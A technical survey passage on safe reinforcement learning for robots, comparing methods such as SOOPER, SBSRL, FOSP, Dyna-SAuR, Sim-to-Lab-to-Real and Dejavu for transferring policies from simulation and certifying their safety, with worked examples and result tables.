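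In the braking example, the designer could also vary the delay. If half the simulators respond immediately and half respond a tenth of a second late, their predictions after one step are 9.4 and 10. The variance that $\lambda$ multiplies is then 0.09 rather than zero. This still works only if someone has thought of the delay or measured the brakes.

### How large should the penalty be?

As and colleagues recommend first measuring the typical variance in simulation, then picking a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty roughly as large as the ordinary cost. On the real system, the designer starts with the largest $\lambda$ in the range and lowers it until the real cost is close to the budget.

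If the first value of $\lambda$ is large enough, the first deployment is safe, and later trials only improve performance. But the search uses data from the target. The published hardware results come from this procedure, so they don't show how well a value chosen entirely in simulation would have worked. Each reduction in $\lambda$ also puts a less cautious policy on the robot. That may be acceptable when a violation means a joint is near its limit, but not when a single violation could injure someone. A designer could instead test each new policy before it takes control.

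The right value of $\lambda$ varies greatly between tasks. On the real car, $\lambda=45$ met the constraint and still allowed good performance. In a simulated pole-balancing task, $\lambda=0.6$ met the constraint for every tested range of motor strength but reduced reward somewhat.

*ConDR* (2026) learns a safety filter with a fixed margin for simulator error and tests it in a pursuit game where the pursuer is faster and the evader slower than the model predicts. The collision rate stays steady until the error is roughly as large as the margin, and then rises. A larger margin tolerates a larger error but makes the filter's estimate of the safe region less accurate.

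Too large a penalty can make a robot avoid useful actions that are safe in reality, or leave no policy within the budget. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) argue that planning for the worst dynamics often makes policies too conservative. Their agent starts cautiously and takes more risk as its estimate of the environment improves, which requires experience in the target environment.

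### Training with disturbed actions

Disturbing the robot's actions during training also creates a margin, and it doesn't require several simulators or a list of uncertain parameters. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train a policy called the guide in a source environment without a task reward. The guide earns a bonus for moving around, because otherwise it could satisfy the safety constraint by standing still. In the main version, random noise replaces part of each action. With 29% noise, a command to brake at full strength has 71% of its intended effect, plus a random disturbance. A delay also disturbs the action, because the robot carries out an old command instead of the new one, so this training might give some protection against a delay the designer overlooked.

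Their safety theorem has three main assumptions. The source and target must allow the same actions. Target states must translate into source states without losing anything that affects safety, which in their experiments only means ignoring the sensor that detects the goal. The possible target dynamics must lie within a bounded distance of one another. If these assumptions hold and the guide's cost budget is no larger than the target's, there is some distance $\delta$ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the source is also safe in every possible target.

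The theorem doesn't determine how much noise is needed to reach that $\delta$. If $\delta$ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe under all those dynamics. Zubia and colleagues therefore tested different amounts of noise on a simulated robot whose mass and friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. The table shows the guide's cost for the worst of 64 combinations of mass and friction, and its average cost over all 64.

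| Action noise | One hazard, budget 5: worst / average | Five hazards, budget 8: worst / average | Eight hazards and eight vases, budget 25: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 / 317 | 863 / 269 | 537 / 89 |
| 12% | 874 / 438 | 843 / 179 | 90 / 34 |
| 23% | 2 / 0.2 | 91 / 22 | 286 / 127 |
| 29% | 3 / 0.1 | 96 / 18 | 859 / 168 |
| 35% | 135 / 12 | 272 / 59 | 834 / 190 |

With one hazard, two of the guides stayed within the budget under every combination. In the two harder environments, no guide stayed within the budget even on average, including those trained with an adversary or rewarded for acting more randomly. More noise didn't consistently help. Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the best amount of noise, because the results come from a single batch of guides.

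In the target environment, the guide helps train a second policy, the student, which learns the actual task. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and the guide then controls the rest of the episode. This can limit the total cost but can't prevent the first violation. With five hazards, high mass and low friction, a guide trained with 29% noise kept the cost close to the budget from the start of the student's training.

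A guide that is safe when acting alone can still be poor at rescuing a student from danger. In the environment with one hazard, the guide trained with 29% noise had a cost of only 3 in the worst case. But when it supervised a student that chose its actions at random from a learned distribution, the student's initial cost under the least favourable combination was nearly three times that of learning from scratch, possibly because the student led the robot into situations that the guide had learned to avoid and so had little practice escaping.

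## Learning after deployment with a safe policy to fall back on

A cautious policy usually earns less reward than the task allows, and the robot needs data from the real environment to learn where it can safely go faster. It can collect those data if the cautious policy takes over whenever a learning policy is about to act unsafely. In Zubia and colleagues' experiments, the guide took over only after the student had incurred a cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which instead checks before each action whether the cautious policy could still finish the episode within the cost budget.

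### The handover rule

SOOPER starts with a fallback policy and a dynamics model that learns from every episode on the real robot. In episode $n$, the model gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and a measure $\sigma_n(s,a)$ of its epistemic uncertainty. A function $f$ belongs to the set of plausible dynamics if, for every state and action,

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a).$$

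It must also have met this condition in all earlier episodes, so the set can only shrink. The model is calibrated if, with high probability, the set contains the real dynamics. Suppose the model predicts that a car will slow to 14 metres per second, with $\sigma_n=0.2$ and $\beta_n=3$. The plausible speeds are then between 13.4 and 14.6 metres per second. If the real car only slows to 15, the model is not calibrated.

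The most cautious estimate of future cost would assume the worst dynamics in the set, but finding them is computationally intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback policy with the central prediction $\mu_n$ and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

$$Q_n(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\rVert\big)\Big].$$

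The learning policy proposes the first action, and the fallback policy chooses all later ones. Wendl and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\lambda$, the estimated cost is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible dynamics. The penalty resembles SPiDR's, but here the uncertainty can shrink as the model learns from the real robot.

Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost of the episode so far and $d$ the budget. The robot carries out the proposed action if

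$$C_t+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the discounted estimate of future cost is 3, the total is 9 and the robot carries out the action. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the fallback policy takes over. That 4.5 might consist of 2.5 in predicted cost and 2 in penalties for uncertainty. If data from later episodes reduce the penalties to 0.5, the estimate drops to 3 and the robot carries out the same action.

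The handover comes in time because the check one step earlier estimated a total below 10 for the previous action followed by the fallback policy. The robot has now taken that action, so handing over keeps the expected total within the budget even though the newly proposed action would not. Rosolia and Borrelli's controller relies on a similar argument, in which every accepted plan leaves a valid plan for the next step. SOOPER's estimate assumes that the fallback policy stays in control until the end, so the proof requires SOOPER not to hand control back. Recovery RL, by contrast, returns control as soon as a proposal passes its test.

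Tracking the cost also gives the learning policy some freedom. If the robot has incurred no cost so far, the whole budget is available, so the robot can try actions that the fallback policy would avoid. But the guarantee covers only the expected cost, so the robot can still go over 10 in an unlucky episode.

### Learning to need the fallback less

The learning policy trains mostly on rollouts simulated with the learned model. SOOPER ends each simulated rollout at the point where the rule would switch to the fallback policy, and gives the agent a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there.

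Suppose a car can reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a wider route. The car would earn 50 points through the gap if nothing interrupted it, but the rule triggers after the first 5 points, and the fallback policy would earn 20 more. The wider route earns 40 without triggering the rule. When rollouts end at the handover, the gap is worth 25 in total, so the agent learns to take the wider route. If the simulation ignored the handover, the gap would appear to be worth 50, so the agent would keep choosing it and the fallback policy would keep taking over on the real track.

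Wendl and colleagues tested this on a cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car. With early endings, costs fell and the fallback policy took over less often as training went on, but costs stayed high without them.

At first, the best policy may fail the check only because the model is too uncertain about the states that policy visits. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus proportional to $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ to the simulated reward, which encourages the agent to visit uncertain states. Data from these states shrink the set of plausible dynamics, so more policies pass the check. In the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus led to too little exploration, while a large one reduced reward in the early episodes.

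This combination has a proven limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best safe policy from the start. Over $N$ episodes, regret grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees explored first and pursued reward later, so their guarantees covered only the final policy.

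Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: a cart and pole, two walking robots, a point robot among hazards, and a race car. The physics in each task differed from the physics the fallback policy had trained on. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All methods started from the same policy. In every task, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that met the constraint. These averages came from batches of 128 runs, so a few runs could have had very high costs even though the average stayed within the budget.

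In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car received 60 commands per second and had to reach a target behind three tyres. Its fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget during learning, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the fallback policy.

### Requiring safety in every sampled world

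An alternative is to check the whole policy before the episode starts. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw $M$ complete versions of the dynamics, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, and simulate each policy in all of them. Their algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if its expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,$$

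where $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Suppose a policy's expected costs in five sampled versions are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12. The average of 4.8 is well within a budget of 10, but the fifth version rules the policy out.

The samples come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each episode, SBSRL moves any prediction outside the currently plausible range to the nearest edge of that range. This makes the samples more alike and allows policies to pass if only an implausible sample had ruled them out.

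The guarantee requires at least one sample to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics in every state and for every action. Nobody needs to know which one it is. The policy meets the constraint in that version too, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. To make such a sample exist with probability $1-\delta$, the theory requires

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-n_s\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}.$$

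Here $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required precision increases. With four state variables, $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the formula gives about 490,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments and five networks in the neural ensemble version. In this example, the theory would guarantee only about a 0.02% probability that 30 samples include a close one.

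A realistic margin makes the gap much wider. The margin is

$$\Delta=\zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of one step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. For an episode of 100 steps with $C_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, keeping the margin to one unit of cost requires $\zeta=0.000005$. If the initial model has a standard deviation of 1 for each state variable, $\phi(\zeta)$ is then above 12, and the formula asks for more than $10^{25}$ samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, because it covers the worst case for a very general class of problems, and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

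SBSRL requires each policy to accumulate a minimum amount of uncertainty, whereas SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose policy A has a predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 2, while policy B has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 5. With a threshold of 3, SBSRL picks B because A falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, both policies qualify, so it picks A for its higher reward. If data reduce the uncertainty so far that no safe policy reaches the threshold, exploration ends and the agent chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

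The theory guarantees that this happens after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as any the agent could reach by gradually changing an initial safe policy while keeping every intermediate policy safe by some margin. This condition can exclude the best policy. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side but every intermediate policy hits it, an agent whose initial policy passes on the left may never discover a better route on the right.

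SBSRL met the constraint in every training episode of two simulated swing-up tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a cart and pole. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. The main experiments sampled each transition independently, as in TS1, which takes less computation but is not covered by the theory. Keeping the samples fixed, as the theory requires, gave similar results in a separate comparison.

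Vignola and colleagues used neural ensembles to compare SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training and earned more reward than the safe baselines. They also tested SBSRL on a race car like the one used for SOOPER. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on its initial policy while keeping its average cost within a budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that checked only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

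### Fine-tuning on a robot arm

FOSP, by Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), also keeps a safe policy to fall back on, but decides probabilistically when to use it. It first trains a world model and a safe policy on recorded data, then freezes that policy and trains a second one in the new environment. At each step, both policies propose an action, and FOSP scores each action by its expected reward minus its expected cost, both scaled by their largest possible values. It picks action $a_k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde Q(s,a_k)/\alpha}$, where $\tilde Q$ is the score and $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is.

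A dangerous proposal can therefore still be chosen. If the scaled reward and cost both lie between 0 and 1, two scores differ by at most 2. With the published $\alpha=10$, the formula gives the action with the better score a probability of at most 55%.

The simulated tests used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the agent saw only camera images. Recovery RL, SafeDreamer (a safe world-model method) and DreamerV3 (which ignores safety) were trained in the same two phases. The table gives averages over the five tasks before and after fine-tuning.

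| Method | Reward: before / after | Cost: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 11.1 / 16.2 | 7.6 / 0.5 |
| SafeDreamer | 6.7 / 12.5 | 7.8 / 1.0 |
| Recovery RL | 3.3 / 6.9 | 18.1 / 0.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 12.2 / 20.8 | 175.8 / 169.5 |

For each task, the recorded data contained 200 runs from a safe policy, 200 from an unsafe one and 200 from a random one. When Cao and colleagues increased the share of safe runs, the resulting policy became too aggressive and often violated the constraint. They attribute this to the world model, which can't predict costs accurately from unbalanced data. Too many unsafe runs made the policy overly cautious.

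The physical test was much less safe. A Franka robot arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles, in three new versions of the task with different shapes or more obstacles. Cao and colleagues recorded 20 tests of each version before, during and after fine-tuning. On average, the arm hit an obstacle in 53% of tests before fine-tuning, 42% during it and 23% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 30% to 58%. The collision rate during fine-tuning may be tolerable with lightweight blocks on a table, but not with people nearby.

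### Treating uncertainty as a failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs no fallback policy at the start. It trains a safety filter entirely inside a learned dynamics model. The user supplies some initial data and a definition of failure, such as a walking robot falling over. The filter has to keep the robot out of failure states and regions where the model is too uncertain. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for every step inside the safe and certain region and a large penalty for leaving it.

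The filter cuts off part of the range of possible actions. If the only action is a steering command between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a nonzero number $u$ between −1 and 1. A positive $u$ sets a lower limit of $2u-1$. With $u=0.25$, the limit is −0.5, so a proposed command of −0.8 becomes −0.5 and a command of 0.3 passes unchanged. With $u=0.75$, only commands of at least 0.5 pass unchanged. A negative $u$ limits steering in the other direction. Larger values of $|u|$ restrict more actions, so training penalises them so that the filter intervenes only as much as necessary. With several action variables, the cut is a plane rather than a single limit.

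In each round, the algorithm trains the dynamics model, then the filter, and then a control policy that collects new data in the environment under the filter's protection. The new data make the model more certain near the edge of the known region, so the next filter can let the robot go further.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the physical limits of the system. The initial data lay far from that goal, so the certain region had to grow considerably. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than either of the other safe methods. The second task used a walking robot with 17 state variables. There, Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as a Lagrangian version of PPO, but its performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the certain region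 is hard to enlarge with their method when there are many state variables. In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method, although a model-based method without a safety mechanism earned more reward.

### What the proofs cover

The safety theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL both assume the following:

- The noise in the environment is Gaussian.
- The dynamics are regular enough for nearby data to be informative, and the designer knows a limit on their complexity.
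- The initial model leaves room for the real dynamics.
- At least one policy is safe under all the dynamics that are plausible at the start.

Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. But a foot striking the ground can change a robot's speed almost instantly, which conflicts with the assumption of regular dynamics. The proof for SOOPER also needs a very large penalty,

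$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of one step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 8,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then use up most of a budget of 10.

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the calibrated model with a neural ensemble and computes $\sigma_n$ from the networks' disagreement. The size of the penalty becomes a tuning parameter. In the cart-and-pole task, higher values made the agent meet the constraint consistently without much loss of reward. SOOPER also met the constraint in all five tasks when Wendl and colleagues added to every action a random disturbance of up to a quarter of the largest command, although the theory doesn't cover this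 noise.

Vignola and colleagues state that the Gaussian process theorems do not apply to the ensemble version of SBSRL, because there is no guarantee that any of the networks is close to the real dynamics. In one cart-and-pole task, five networks were enough, and adding more increased the safety margin but slightly reduced the reward. Eisele and colleagues say their filter protects the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the region treated as certain.

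All three methods can therefore miss errors that the networks share. In the slippery zone from *When World Models Lie*, SOOPER would add almost no penalty, the sampled versions in SBSRL would be nearly identical, and Dyna-SAuR would treat the zone as certain. But unlike a policy that never learns after deployment, these methods can correct such an error after the first visit.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

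In SOOPER's simulated transfer tasks, the fallback policy came from SPiDR. This only partly explains how to get a fallback policy for a real robot, because As and colleagues recommend choosing SPiDR's penalty by testing policies on the real system.

Recorded data often depend on an earlier safe policy. In a second hardware test, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget. But the policy used to collect those steps came from a simulator. The race-car test of SBSRL also began with 25,000 steps from a safe but slow policy.

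Other data sets include failures. A person steered the Franka arm through 200 recorded runs, and it touched an obstacle in 50 of them. Dyna-SAuR can start from records of any controller, but its failure counts exclude the initial data collection. Initial data could instead come from demonstrations without violations, such as the slow first lap that Rosolia and Borrelli suggest for a racing car. Wendl and colleagues mention that fallback policies could be learned from demonstrations, but their experiments used only simulators and data from existing policies.

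The simplest fallback is a hand-written rule such as "brake", though braking is safe only where the robot can stop in time. Wendl and colleagues compared such a rule with a learned fallback policy in a task where a robot had to find a goal half the size of the one the fallback policy had trained on. When the policy being trained started as a copy of the learned fallback, both fallbacks kept the cost within the budget, but the agent learned faster with the learned one. When it started from scratch, the agent failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback, so the prior policy was valuable as a starting point as well as for protection.

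If the fallback policy is itself unsafe, SOOPER has no other policy to switch to. Even when the estimated cost exceeds the budget at the first step, the rule puts the fallback policy in control. The estimate may also miss the problem. In the earlier example of the delayed brakes, an initial model based on the same simulator would share the fallback policy's error.

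## Checking a policy before it is deployed

Because a fallback policy may be unsafe, someone has to check it before it takes control. The right check depends on what the user needs to know. A manufacturer selling ten thousand home robots wants to know how often they will succeed across all their customers' homes, while the owner of one warehouse robot wants to know whether a new policy is safe in that warehouse. Statistical guarantees exist for both cases, but they need different data and fail for different reasons.

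### A laboratory stage between simulation and reality

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds an intermediate stage between a robot's training in simulation and its deployment. In the Sim stage, the robot practises in randomly furnished rooms where collisions do no harm. In the Lab stage, it fine-tunes its policy in rooms closer to those it will work in, and should rarely collide. In the Real stage, it works in new rooms from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

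As in Recovery RL, a safety critic decides whether the robot follows its performance policy, which heads for the goal, or its backup policy. Let $g(s)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minus sign, so that it rises to zero on contact. The critic learns from

$$Q(o_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s_t)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s_t),\;\min_{a'}Q(o_{t+1},a')\Big\},$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes, such as a camera image. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $Q$ is the highest value of $g$ that the robot will reach if it takes action $a_t$ and then steers as safely as possible. The backup policy takes over when $Q$ for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. If distances are in metres, a threshold of −0.10 means that it intervenes when the predicted clearance falls below 10 centimetres.

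Suppose a robot steers as safely as it can and passes an obstacle at distances of 30, 10 and 20 centimetres. At the start of training, $\gamma=0.8$ and the critic's target for the first step is −0.14. As training raises $\gamma$ towards 1, the target approaches −0.10, the negative of the closest distance in metres. The critic in Recovery RL would learn nothing about danger from this run, because it registers only collisions.

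The performance policy also receives a list of random numbers, $z$, which stays fixed for a whole episode. Training in the Sim stage rewards the policy when a classifier can guess $z$ from its behaviour, so different values of $z$ come to produce different routes, such as passing a table on the left or on the right. In the Lab stage, fine-tuning changes only the distribution of $z$ and leaves the networks frozen. This makes it possible to calculate how much fine-tuning has changed the robot's behaviour, a quantity the guarantee requires.

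### A bound for new rooms

A robot that succeeds in 85% of its Lab rooms may do worse in new ones, because it has adapted to the Lab rooms. The bound subtracts an allowance for this. Hsu and colleagues adapted it from *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018); PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $P_0$ be the distribution of policies after the Sim stage and $P$ the distribution after the Lab stage. Let $\hat R(P)$ be the average success rate in $N$ Lab rooms, where a run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected success rate $R(P)$ in new rooms satisfies

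$$R(P)\ge \hat R(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how much fine-tuning changed the distribution. For example, shifting each of 20 random numbers by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 10. With a divergence of 10, 99% confidence and an 85% success rate in the Lab, the guarantee depends on the number of rooms as follows.

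| Lab rooms | Allowance | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 points | 55% |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 75% |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 82% |

Hsu and colleagues write that a reasonably tight bound takes at least a few hundred Lab environments, and they used simulated ones. Even with the slightly tighter version of the formula used in their calculations, guaranteeing a 99.9% success rate would take about 10,000 Lab rooms with no failures and no fine-tuning.

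Hsu and colleagues tested robots that navigated by colour camera. The simpler task was to find a green door in a room two metres square with randomly placed obstacles, and the harder one was to reach a given location among realistic furniture. The five Lab settings included higher minimum speeds, denser furniture and realistic room layouts. Their method reduced violations by 4% to 77% during Lab training and by 26% to 54% in new rooms, compared with earlier methods whose critics learn only from collisions.

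The intervention threshold had a large effect. In the realistic rooms, the success rate was 68% with a threshold of −0.05, 79% with −0.10 and 76% with −0.15. In one run with the most cautious setting, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and towards a wall, where it got stuck.

The guaranteed rates for success and for safety ranged from 70% to 90%, and the measured rates in new simulated rooms were above the guarantee in every setting. These figures are useful for comparing robots, but even 90% allows a failure in one run out of ten. They are also averages, so a guarantee of 75% would hold even if the robot succeeded every time in three quarters of homes and crashed every time in the rest.

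### When the rooms come from somewhere else

The proof treats the Lab rooms as a random sample of the rooms the robot will work in. Suppose one home in ten has a glass door, which the robot always hits, and the robot succeeds in 90% of the other homes. Its overall success rate is 81%, so a guarantee of at least 75% success is correct. If the manufacturer sells the robot to a housing complex where every flat has a glass door, it will fail in all of them. The guarantee is still correct for the original mix of homes, but it doesn't apply to this complex.

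The success rate can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any group of environments. If 30% of the new homes are of a kind that never occurred in the Lab, a guaranteed success rate of 75% drops to 45% at best, and adding more Lab rooms from the old distribution doesn't help.

The same gap separates the simulated Lab rooms from real ones. Hsu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces, and it was safer and more successful than robots trained with the comparison methods. They regard this as support for the bound, but ten spaces are a small sample. A robot that succeeds in only 60% of such spaces would succeed in at least eight out of ten about 17% of the time. The filter also depends on familiar surroundings. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes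 filters with this kind of backup policy as strong within their training distribution but vulnerable outside it.

The robot can also calculate bounds while it is moving. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a planner that chooses each short plan to minimise upper bounds on the plan's expected cost and its probability of breaking a constraint. Each bound covers only that plan and depends on what the robot can currently observe, so it can't show in advance that a whole journey will be safe.

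### Estimating the cost of a policy that has never acted

The warehouse owner needs to know how a policy will perform in one particular warehouse. Running it there would show this, but could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, estimate the policy's cost without running it. Their method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the baseline, the safe policy already in use, to test a candidate policy trained in simulation.

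Suppose a car's baseline policy brakes early at 80% of bends and late at 20%. Early braking never leads to a kerb strike, and late braking leads to one a tenth of the time. In 1,000 bends, the baseline brakes late 200 times and hits the kerb about 20 times. A candidate policy that brakes late at half of bends would do so 2.5 times as often, so each of the 20 strikes counts as 2.5, which gives an estimate of about 50 strikes per 1,000 bends. This is correct, because the candidate would brake late 500 times and hit the kerb in a tenth of those cases.

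This reweighting is called importance sampling. For a baseline $\pi$ and a candidate $\tilde\pi$, the weight after several decisions is the product

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight gives, on average, the cost the candidate would have incurred. The calculation doesn't need a model of the car, because the car responds to a braking command the same way whichever policy gives it. But the baseline has to act somewhat randomly, because if it never braked late, the recordings would contain no information about late braking.

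Products of weights can become enormous. Ten late brakings in a row have a weight of $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500, so one rare run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates in training for differing from the baseline, and caps the product at $\rho_{\max}$. The estimate from one run of $H$ steps is

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Capping each factor separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 on every factor, the estimate could never exceed the baseline's own average cost, however dangerous the candidate.

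### Betting against the cost limit

An average of $X$ below the cost limit is not enough, because the recordings may happen to contain few accidents. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound $U_n$ from $n$ runs, and deploys the candidate, or "promotes" it, if

$$U_n+c_{>H}\le \ell.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost limit, and $c_{>H}$ is the most cost that could occur after the recording ends. With runs of 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, $c_{>H}$ is about 0.004. With runs of 100 steps, as in one of the benchmarks, it is about 37, far above the limit of 1.4. A policy can pass the test there only if episodes really end at step 100 and no further cost follows.

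The bound comes from a betting argument. Dividing $X$ by its largest possible value gives a scaled cost $Y$ between 0 and 1. To test the claim that the average of $Y$ is at least $m$, a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each run. After the run, the bettor multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda(m-Y)$, so it grows when $Y$ is below $m$. If the claim is true, the capital cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The bettor can therefore reject the claim once the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, with a risk of error of at most $\alpha$. The bound $U_n$ is the smallest value above which the bettor can reject every $m$, converted back to units of cost.

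An ordinary confidence bound is valid for an amount of data fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly until the candidate policy passes raises the chance of error. Dejavu's guarantee holds across repeated checks, so it can check after every batch of recordings and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

On the half-cheetah benchmark, this takes roughly 350 runs, even if none of them incurs any cost. The cost limit is 5, but the weights are capped at about 2.7, so $X$ can be as high as 272. At the largest stake the method allows, a run with no cost raises the capital by less than 1%, and with $\alpha=0.0375$ the capital has to reach about 27.

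### An unlimited series of tests

A system that keeps improving needs a new test for every candidate. If each test has a 3.75% chance of promoting an unsafe policy, the guaranteed limit on the total rises to 7.5% after two tests and becomes meaningless after 27. Tangri and Calliess instead divide a fixed lifetime allowance $\alpha$ among all future tests. In the simplest schedule, test $k$, counting from zero, gets

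$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

These shares add up to $\alpha$ over an infinite series. With an allowance of 0.075, the first three are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. The schedule becomes impractical because later tests need more data. On the half-cheetah, each test can collect at most 1,024 runs. After about thirty tests, the share would be too small to promote a candidate even if all 1,024 runs had zero cost.

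Dejavu avoids some of this waste. After a refusal, it tests the next candidate on the same recordings and collects more only if needed. After a promotion, it must discard the recordings because they came from the old baseline. But it passes the successful test's share of the allowance for unsafe promotions on to the next test, since promoting a safe candidate uses none of that allowance. The published schedule also holds back part of each share in case the first candidate fails.

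| Test | Simplest schedule | Dejavu, all candidates promoted | Dejavu, all candidates refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0271 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0318 | 0.0031 |

If every candidate passes, the share keeps rising towards about 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. The experiments allowed a further 0.025 for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe, meaning that its expected cost exceeded the limit. The probability that Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy is then at most 10%.

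### What a bad simulator costs

The simulator produces the candidate policies but isn't used to test them. If it is too optimistic, more of the candidates will be unsafe or only just safe. An unsafe candidate fails the test unless the recordings are unusually favourable, and the allowance already covers that risk. A barely safe candidate can pass but needs more data.

Suppose a half-cheetah candidate has a cost of 4 in simulation, and the limit is 5. If the simulator is right, then in theory a test at a level of 0.0375 needs at least 1,700 runs on average. If the real cost is 4.8, it needs at least 8,700. One test can collect only 1,024 runs, so the candidate would probably fail either way, although later candidates could reuse the recordings. Dejavu also abandons a test early when the candidate seems unlikely to pass, which may reject a good policy but doesn't make deployment less safe.

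Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 random seeds for each. All three "production" environments were simulators, with physics less favourable than in training.

- A half-cheetah had to run fast without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Its production motors were 10% to 30% stronger than those in training.
- A point robot had to reach a goal among 16 hazards. In production, its motors were also stronger, and each command took effect one step late.
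- An agent had to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. Its moves succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in production.

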